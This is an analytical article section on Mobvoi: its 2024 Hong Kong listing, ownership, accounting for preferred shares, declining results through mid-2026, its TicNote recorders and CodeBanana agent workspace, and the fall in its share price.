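Mobvoi filed for a Hong Kong listing in May 2023, about a month after it launched Sequence Monkey. *China AI player Mobvoi files for Hong Kong IPO* (Ku, 2023) reported the company's claim that it had the largest revenue of any Chinese AI company focused on content generation. Mobvoi was then reportedly hoping to raise US$200 million to US$300 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google-Backed AI Firm Is Hong Kong’s Latest Stock Debut Flop* (2024).

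The offering in April 2024 was much smaller. Mobvoi sold 84.568 million new shares, 5.7% of the enlarged company, at HK$3.80 each, near the bottom of the HK$3.70 to HK$4.10 range. This raised HK$321.4 million (US$41 million), or HK$267.3 million after expenses of HK$54.0 million. The company had earmarked 44.3% of the net proceeds for its models, or about HK$118 million (US$15 million) at the final price. Another 35.7% was for developing and marketing products, and the rest was for acquisitions and general purposes.

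Mobvoi (2024) reported that the public had applied for 117.39 times the shares available to it. The public portion was originally a tenth of the offering, or 8.457 million shares worth about HK$32 million, so people applied for some 993 million shares. Because applicants could expect only a fraction of what they requested, they had a reason to request more. One in four of the 4,903 people who applied for 1,000 shares received them, while those who applied for a million received 12,000 each.

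Demand was weaker among professional investors. They applied for 1.58 times the shares in their portion, which was initially nine times larger than the public one. Heavy public demand triggered a clawback, which moved shares from the professional portion to the public one and left each group with half the offering.

Two state-backed funds, which had committed in advance as cornerstone investors, took 29% of the shares on offer, worth about HK$95 million. One belongs to Beijing's Zhongguancun Development Group and the other to the Nanjing Economic and Technological Development Zone, where Mobvoi now has its headquarters. Pandaily took their participation as recognition of Mobvoi's long-term value. But local governments also invest to attract companies and jobs, so their purchase is weaker evidence about the price than an ordinary fund's would be.

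Mobvoi's share price fell by as much as 21.6% on the first day, to HK$2.98 (Kwok, 2024, *AI group Mobvoi drops in Hong Kong debut*). At 10:30 that morning it stood at HK$3.09, 18.9% below the offer price. Investors were wary of new listings that week. The tea chain Sichuan Baicha Baidao had fallen 26.9% on its debut the day before, and Tianjin Construction 39.2%. But the wider Hong Kong market rose on the day Mobvoi listed, so general pessimism does not explain the fall.

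### Shareholders at the listing

After the offering, Mobvoi had 1,491,493,482 shares. At HK$3.80 each, the company was worth HK$5.67 billion, or about US$723 million, slightly less than the US$757 million at which investors had valued it after the last private round in 2019.

| Shareholder | Stake after the listing |
|---|---|
| Li Zhifei | 25.20% |
| SIG, two funds | 16.07% |
| Google | 12.51% |
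| HongShan | 10.30% |
| GoerTek | 9.46% |
| ZhenFund and an affiliate | 3.94% |
| Li Yuanyuan | 2.85% |
| Xin Lei | 2.83% |
| Other earlier shareholders | 11.17% |
| Buyers in the offering | 5.67% |

Li owned 26.72% of Mobvoi before the listing. The company issued new shares and none of the early shareholders sold, so his stake and theirs shrank in the same proportion. He holds his shares through a company that belongs almost entirely to a family trust he set up. His shares were worth about HK$1.43 billion at the offer price.

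Li, Li Yuanyuan and Lei agreed in December 2019 to act together in matters concerning the company, and reaffirmed the agreement in December 2023. Their combined stake at the listing was 30.88%. The ten largest shareholders or groups held 93% of the company, and Mobvoi warned that the share price could move substantially even when few shares changed hands.

### The "first AIGC stock"

Pandaily called Mobvoi the "first stock of AIGC" and suggested that it might become a pioneer of China's large-model industry. One argument for the label was that Mobvoi had the largest AIGC revenue in China in 2022, according to the research firm China Insights Consultancy. But the Chinese AIGC market was worth only about RMB400 million that year, and Mobvoi's share was about a tenth. AIGC products brought in 8% of Mobvoi's revenue in 2022 and 23% in 2023.

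| RMB million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGC products | 6.8 | 39.9 | 117.6 |
| AI services for companies | 52.7 | 263.0 | 225.6 |
| Devices and accessories | 338.4 | 197.3 | 163.8 |
| Total revenue | 397.9 | 500.2 | 507.1 |
| Total without the largest car customer | 394.7 | 287.2 | 368.3 |
| Operating profit or loss | −61.8 | 71.6 | −47.5 |

The biggest weakness in these figures is Mobvoi's dependence on its largest car customer. KrASIA identifies the customer as Volkswagen, and the draft prospectus describes it as Mobvoi's partner in the car joint venture. From October 2021, the customer paid for patents, copyrights and know-how behind an in-car speech system. This work brought in RMB213.0 million in 2022, or 42.6% of Mobvoi's revenue, and ended in June 2023. Without it, Mobvoi's revenue was lower in 2023 than in 2021. A new car customer brought in only RMB4.0 million in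 2023, and its next contract was worth RMB1.2 million. Mobvoi expected revenue from services for companies to fall in 2024.

Pandaily also wrote that Mobvoi had become able to sustain its own profits, because its adjusted result was positive in both 2022 and 2023. The adjusted profit of RMB17.5 million for 2023 excludes RMB41.7 million in share awards to staff and RMB24.7 million in listing costs. Without these adjustments, the company made an operating loss. Share awards usually recur, unlike listing costs, so the business was roughly breaking even at best.

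Pandaily also misleadingly describes Mobvoi's AIGC business as global. Nearly half of Mobvoi's revenue over three years came from abroad, but more than 99% of its AIGC revenue came from mainland China. Foreign customers mostly bought watches and other devices.

The offer price valued Mobvoi at HK$5.67 billion, about 10 times its 2023 revenue and 44 times its AIGC revenue. Investors had to expect rapid growth to justify that valuation. China Insights Consultancy expected the Chinese AIGC market to reach RMB32.6 billion in 2027. If Mobvoi kept a tenth of that market, AIGC alone would bring in RMB3.3 billion a year, more than six times the company's total 2023 revenue, and the valuation would look low.

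That share was hard to keep. Mobvoi warned in its prospectus that leading technology companies had signalled a price war in AIGC. Li had argued against selling AI services in 2017 because of the same risk. Mobvoi now depended on AIGC software for its growth, and had far less money to spend on its models than those larger companies did.

### Redeemable preferred shares and the RMB4.13 billion deficit

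At the end of 2023, Mobvoi's reported liabilities exceeded its assets by RMB4.13 billion. Most of this gap came from redeemable preferred shares it had sold to investors before the listing. Because Mobvoi might have to buy these shares back, accounting rules treat them as debt, even though the investors may never ask for their money.

Suppose a company raises RMB100 million from redeemable shares and spends RMB40 million of it, while the price at which it might have to buy back the shares rises to RMB150 million. Its accounts now show assets of RMB60 million, a debt of RMB150 million and a deficit of RMB90 million. The deficit consists of the RMB40 million it spent and the RMB50 million increase in the buy-back price, which it has to record as a loss. If the company then lists and the shares convert into ordinary ones, it no longer has to buy them back. The debt becomes equity, and the deficit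 of RMB90 million turns into positive equity of RMB60 million.

At the end of 2023, Mobvoi had assets of RMB407 million. It recorded its redeemable shares, including some ordinary shares with similar rights, as a liability of RMB4,354 million, and had other liabilities of RMB184 million. Without the redeemable shares, its equity would have been about RMB223 million. An increase in the recorded value of those shares, which required no cash, accounted for RMB754 million of the company's RMB803 million loss for 2023.

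All these shares converted automatically at the listing. Mobvoi recorded a final charge of RMB480 million on them in 2024 and ended that year with equity of RMB304 million. The conversion raised no money, but the early investors gave up their right to repayment in return for shares they could sell on the stock market once a six-month lock-up ended in October 2024. Mobvoi had only RMB144 million in cash at the end of 2023 and could not have bought back the shares if the holders had been entitled to demand it. This may help explain why the company went ahead with an offering that raised much less than it had reportedly hoped for.

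## Chief executive of a listed company since 2024

### Posts and shareholding

In August 2026 Li was still Mobvoi's chairman, executive director and chief executive, according to the company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Under Hong Kong's corporate governance code, different people should hold the posts of chairman and chief executive. The chairman leads the board, which supervises the chief executive. A listed company may depart from the code if it explains why. Mobvoi's board argues that Li has run the business and its strategy for years, so combining the posts keeps the leadership consistent and lets the company decide quickly. The board thinks its other governance measures keep power in balance, and it will consider splitting the posts "at an appropriate time".

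Three of the five directors are independent, and they make up the whole audit committee. The other executive director is Li Yuanyuan, the co-founder and chief operating officer, who sits on the committees for directors' pay and appointments. She and Li Zhifei have agreed to act together as shareholders, so she is unlikely to be much of a check on him.

According to Mobvoi's annual report, Li's family trust held 375.9 million shares, or 24.27% of the company, at the end of 2025. He also had options on another 8.0 million (0.52%). Because of his agreement with Li Yuanyuan and Xin Lei, their 5.99% also counts as his under Hong Kong's rules, which brings his total interest to 30.78%. Li does not seem to have sold any shares since the listing. His stake was 25.20% then, and it has shrunk because the company issued new shares.

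### Results since the listing

Mobvoi's revenue has fallen in each full year since 2023, and the fall became much steeper in 2026.

| RMB million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 507.1 | 390.3 | 323.0 | 178.9 | 78.7 |
| Software | 343.2 | 238.1 | 148.8 | 80.6 | 42.5 |
| Hardware | 163.8 | 152.2 | 174.2 | 98.3 | 36.2 |
| Gross profit | 326.1 | 203.4 | 161.7 | 106.3 | 36.6 |
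| Operating loss | 47.5 | 207.1 | 67.8 | 1.8 | 49.2 |
| Net loss | 802.6 | 721.5 | 68.9 | 2.9 | 49.6 |
| Staff (approximate) | 330 | – | 150 | – | 138 |

The fall in 2024 came from the loss of work for other companies, above all the car contract that had ended in June 2023. Revenue from AIGC software still rose 88.5% to more than RMB220 million, according to a company release, ACN Newswire's *Mobvoi 2024 Annual Results Announcement* (2025). That leaves less than RMB20 million for all other software and services, compared with RMB226 million in 2023. But the AIGC growth was expensive, as Mobvoi spent RMB196.0 million on selling and marketing in 2024, nearly as much as its gross profit.

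In its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*, published in March 2026, Mobvoi reported that its loss had narrowed by 90.5%. The arithmetic is correct, but RMB480.5 million of the 2024 loss was the final accounting charge on the redeemable preferred shares, which ended with the listing. The operating loss, which excludes this charge, fell by 67%, from RMB207.1 million to RMB67.8 million. Mobvoi's adjusted loss, which also excludes share awards and listing costs, fell by 72.6%. The business therefore improved a lot in 2025, but by less than the 90.5% figure suggests.

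Mobvoi also described the result as "a clear trend of loss narrowing", which is harder to defend. Its *截至2025年6月30日止六個月中期業績公告* (2025), published in August 2025, reported 10% revenue growth for the first half of that year and a result close to break-even. Other income, such as interest and government subsidies, contributed RMB12.5 million. Subtracting the first half from the full year leaves an operating loss of about RMB66 million on revenue of RMB144 million for the second half, a far worse result than in the first.

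Mobvoi's revenue fell 56% from a year earlier in the first half of 2026. Management calls this "a proactive choice". It cut spending on older AIGC tools for dubbing and digital humans, sold discontinued devices at reduced prices, and moved resources to two newer lines, the TicNote recorders and the CodeBanana workspace. In the same filing, however, Mobvoi gives stronger competition and the rising cost of winning customers as reasons for the cuts. It also acknowledges that its AIGC tools had gradually lost their competitive advantages and that some corporate customers were taking longer to buy.

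Both accounts can be true, since a company can choose to leave a market where it is losing. But the pressure came first, as Mobvoi had already blamed competition and customer costs in August 2025, when software revenue was down 21.7%. For hardware, the word "proactive" is doubtful. In March 2026 the company was still naming smart hardware as its "growth engine" for the year. Hardware revenue then fell by 63% in the first half, and the discounts left a gross profit of only RMB0.5 million. The 2025 reports together imply that hardware earned a gross profit of only about RMB4 million on sales of RMB76 million in the second half of that year, so the trouble had started before the company published its March outlook.

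The cuts saved money. Selling and marketing costs fell by RMB26 million and research costs by RMB11 million, but gross profit fell by RMB70 million.

In June 2026 Mobvoi had RMB174 million in cash, deposits and current financial investments, and RMB22 million in bank loans. The total net of loans had fallen by about RMB54 million in six months, and at that rate the money would last until late 2027. Customers' advance payments halved over the same six months, from RMB34.1 million to RMB17.4 million, which may mean that subscription income will keep falling.

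### TicNote and Shadow AI

TicNote is a family of recorders for people who spend much of their working day in conversation. The first, in 2025, was a thin recording card. In December 2025 Mobvoi launched TicNote Pods on Kickstarter, earphones with their own 4G connection that can upload a recording without a phone or Wi-Fi. The TicNote Watch followed in June 2026, returning Li to smartwatches, the product that made Mobvoi known. It records, transcribes and summarises conversations without a phone, and also tracks exercise and sleep. McNeal (2026), in *Mobvoi’s TicNote Watch is built for nonstop note-taking without a smartphone*, reported its launch at US$249 on 30 September, with an introductory price of US$199.

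Once the device's recording reaches Mobvoi's servers, software transcribes it and an AI agent called Shadow AI works on the text. The agent can summarise a meeting, pick out the main points, translate, draw a mind map, turn the material into a podcast or search several files to answer a question. Since version 2.0, colleagues have been able to put a project's recordings and documents into a shared collection on a platform called TicNote Cloud, which both they and the agent can use. If someone leaves, the record of their discussions with a client remains in the collection.

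Mobvoi plans to make money first by selling the device and then by charging a continuing subscription for the software, in line with Li's 2017 argument for hardware. But the software is the valuable part, and another company could supply it.

An edition that Mobvoi released in July 2026 with WeCom, Tencent's messaging service for workplaces, illustrates this. IT之家's *出门问问联合企业微信推出AI录音合作款* (2026) describes how it works:

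1. An employee records a meeting and presses a button to mark important moments.
2. The recorder uploads an hour of sound in about 20 seconds, directly to WeCom.
3. WeCom's AI transcribes it, separates the speakers, writes a summary and extracts the tasks that people agreed on.
4. In face-to-face conversations, it can also name colleagues who have registered their voices beforehand, once they confirm, and add each task to the right person's list.

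The recorder runs for more than 32 hours, and owners can wipe it remotely if they lose it. WeCom has 14 million organisations as customers, so Mobvoi could sell many recorders through the partnership. But the transcripts and task lists end up in Tencent's software, which gives those customers less reason to subscribe to Mobvoi's.

Mobvoi also has larger competitors. On 26 November 2026 Alibaba, which has its own Qwen language models, began selling a recorder in Japan for ¥26,800. It recognises speech in 120 languages, according to ケータイ Watch's *アリババからAIボイスレコーダー「QwenNote A1」が発売、120言語の音声認識に対応* (2026). On 8 December the phone maker Nothing plans to launch earbuds that record and transcribe calls and meetings, according to TechNode's *Nothing previews Ear (note) AI earbuds that record calls and meetings* (2026). The Pods' 4G connection may set them apart for a while, but transcription and summaries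 are now common.

Mobvoi does not report sales of its TicNote recorders separately. All its hardware brought in RMB36.2 million in the first half of 2026, including the discontinued devices it was clearing out, so the recorders must have brought in less than that.

### CodeBanana and a company organised around agents

CodeBanana grew out of the way Mobvoi uses AI agents internally. In its annual report for 2025, the company described it as a cloud platform for coding agents, which write and change software on request. By the time Mobvoi officially launched it in April 2026, it had become a more general workspace for companies.

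CodeBanana organises work by project. Each project has a group chat, files and a record of earlier decisions, all of which the AI agents can use. If a team wants to change how customers sign up for a service, for example, the product manager describes the change in the chat and an agent builds a working prototype. Colleagues in marketing comment on it, and an engineer asks the agent to revise the code and then checks the result. The agent works from the same discussion as the staff, so nobody has to explain the project again to a separate chatbot. Teams can also save a procedure that worked and reuse it in other projects.

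Mobvoi has not reported how many companies pay for CodeBanana. In August 2026 it still planned to speed up opening the platform to outside customers, so CodeBanana's revenue was probably small.

Li wants Mobvoi to work this way too. His plan, which he calls "organizational AI-ization", has two main parts. The first is to change people's jobs. Mobvoi would have fewer layers of management and "full-stack" employees, each using agents to handle a task from start to finish instead of passing parts to specialists. Teams would build a prototype early and discuss it. The second part is to record the conversations and decisions that usually stay in people's heads or private messages, and collect them in a knowledge base that agents can use. Mobvoi is also the first customer for its own products, since TicNote would capture the meetings and CodeBanana would hold the projects.

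Li told shareholders that the company's operating data "fully reflected" the success of this plan in 2025. He cited a 54.7% fall in operating costs and a 22.5% rise in revenue per employee.

The first is misleading. Research, selling and administrative expenses together fell by 42%, from RMB421 million to RMB244 million. The 54.7% figure matches the fall in administrative expenses alone, from RMB88.3 million to RMB40.0 million. Part of that fall came from the end of RMB17.9 million in listing costs, which had nothing to do with AI agents.

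Revenue per employee rose by 22.5%, but only because staff numbers fell faster than revenue. Revenue fell by 17%, so the workforce must have shrunk by about a third. Revenue per employee has since fallen, from RMB2.15 million in 2025, based on 150 employees at the end of the year, to an annual rate of about RMB1.14 million in the first half of 2026, based on 138.

Research spending is the most relevant cost, because programmers can hand more of their work to agents than most people can. It fell by 43% in 2025, to RMB77.7 million, and by another 29% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Mobvoi attributes the latest fall mainly to the use of AI throughout its work. For 2025, it also cited dropping less promising projects. The accounts don't show how much of the decline came from needing fewer programmers because agents write the code, and how much from developing less.

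Agents quite plausibly helped, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Mobvoi says that development has become faster but gives no measurements comparing similar projects before and after the change, such as the time and number of people they took. It would need such a comparison to show how much agents helped.

The lower spending also limits what Li can do with his own models. By the end of 2025 Mobvoi had spent HK$95 million of its listing proceeds on developing its large language model. It had HK$33 million left for this, to spend by the end of 2026.

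### The share price and Google's sale

Mobvoi's shares lost most of their value within months of the listing. HongShan sold some of its shares at HK$0.94 on 31 October 2024, soon after the lock-up ended, according to Simply Wall St's *Mobvoi Ownership*. That was about a quarter of the HK$3.80 offer price. Filings collected by etnet show that HongShan sold more shares at HK$0.949 in November and at HK$0.665 on 9 January 2025.

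On 20 January 2025, about nine months after the listing, Google sold 329,000 shares for HK$169,800, reducing its stake from 12.01% to 11.99%, Yang reported in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The sale was less than 0.2% of Google's holding, so it is weak evidence of Google's opinion of the company. Google received about HK$0.52 a share, 86% below the offer price. At the sale price, its remaining shares were worth about US$12 million, compared with the US$41.9 million it had paid in 2015 and 2019.

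Such a small sale became public because large shareholders in Hong Kong have to report when their stake crosses a whole percentage point, in this case 12%. Other sales may therefore have gone unreported. Google clearly kept selling, as it does not appear on Mobvoi's list of shareholders with at least 5% at the end of 2025. If the list is complete, Google sold more than half of its remaining shares that year. Its exact stake is no longer public.

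Other early investors also reduced their holdings. HongShan and a ZhenFund vehicle that it controls held 182.5 million shares in January 2025 and 122.8 million at the end of the year, and GoerTek has sold about 20 million since the listing. SIG kept nearly all of its shares.

The share price recovered slightly after Google's first reported sale, to HK$0.67 on 21 January 2026, according to Stock Analysis' *Mobvoi Inc. (HKG:2438)*. That was 82% below the offer price and valued the company at about HK$1.04 billion. Li's shares, worth HK$1.43 billion at the offer price, were worth about HK$250 million. The sharp fall in revenue for the first half of 2026 became public seven months later.
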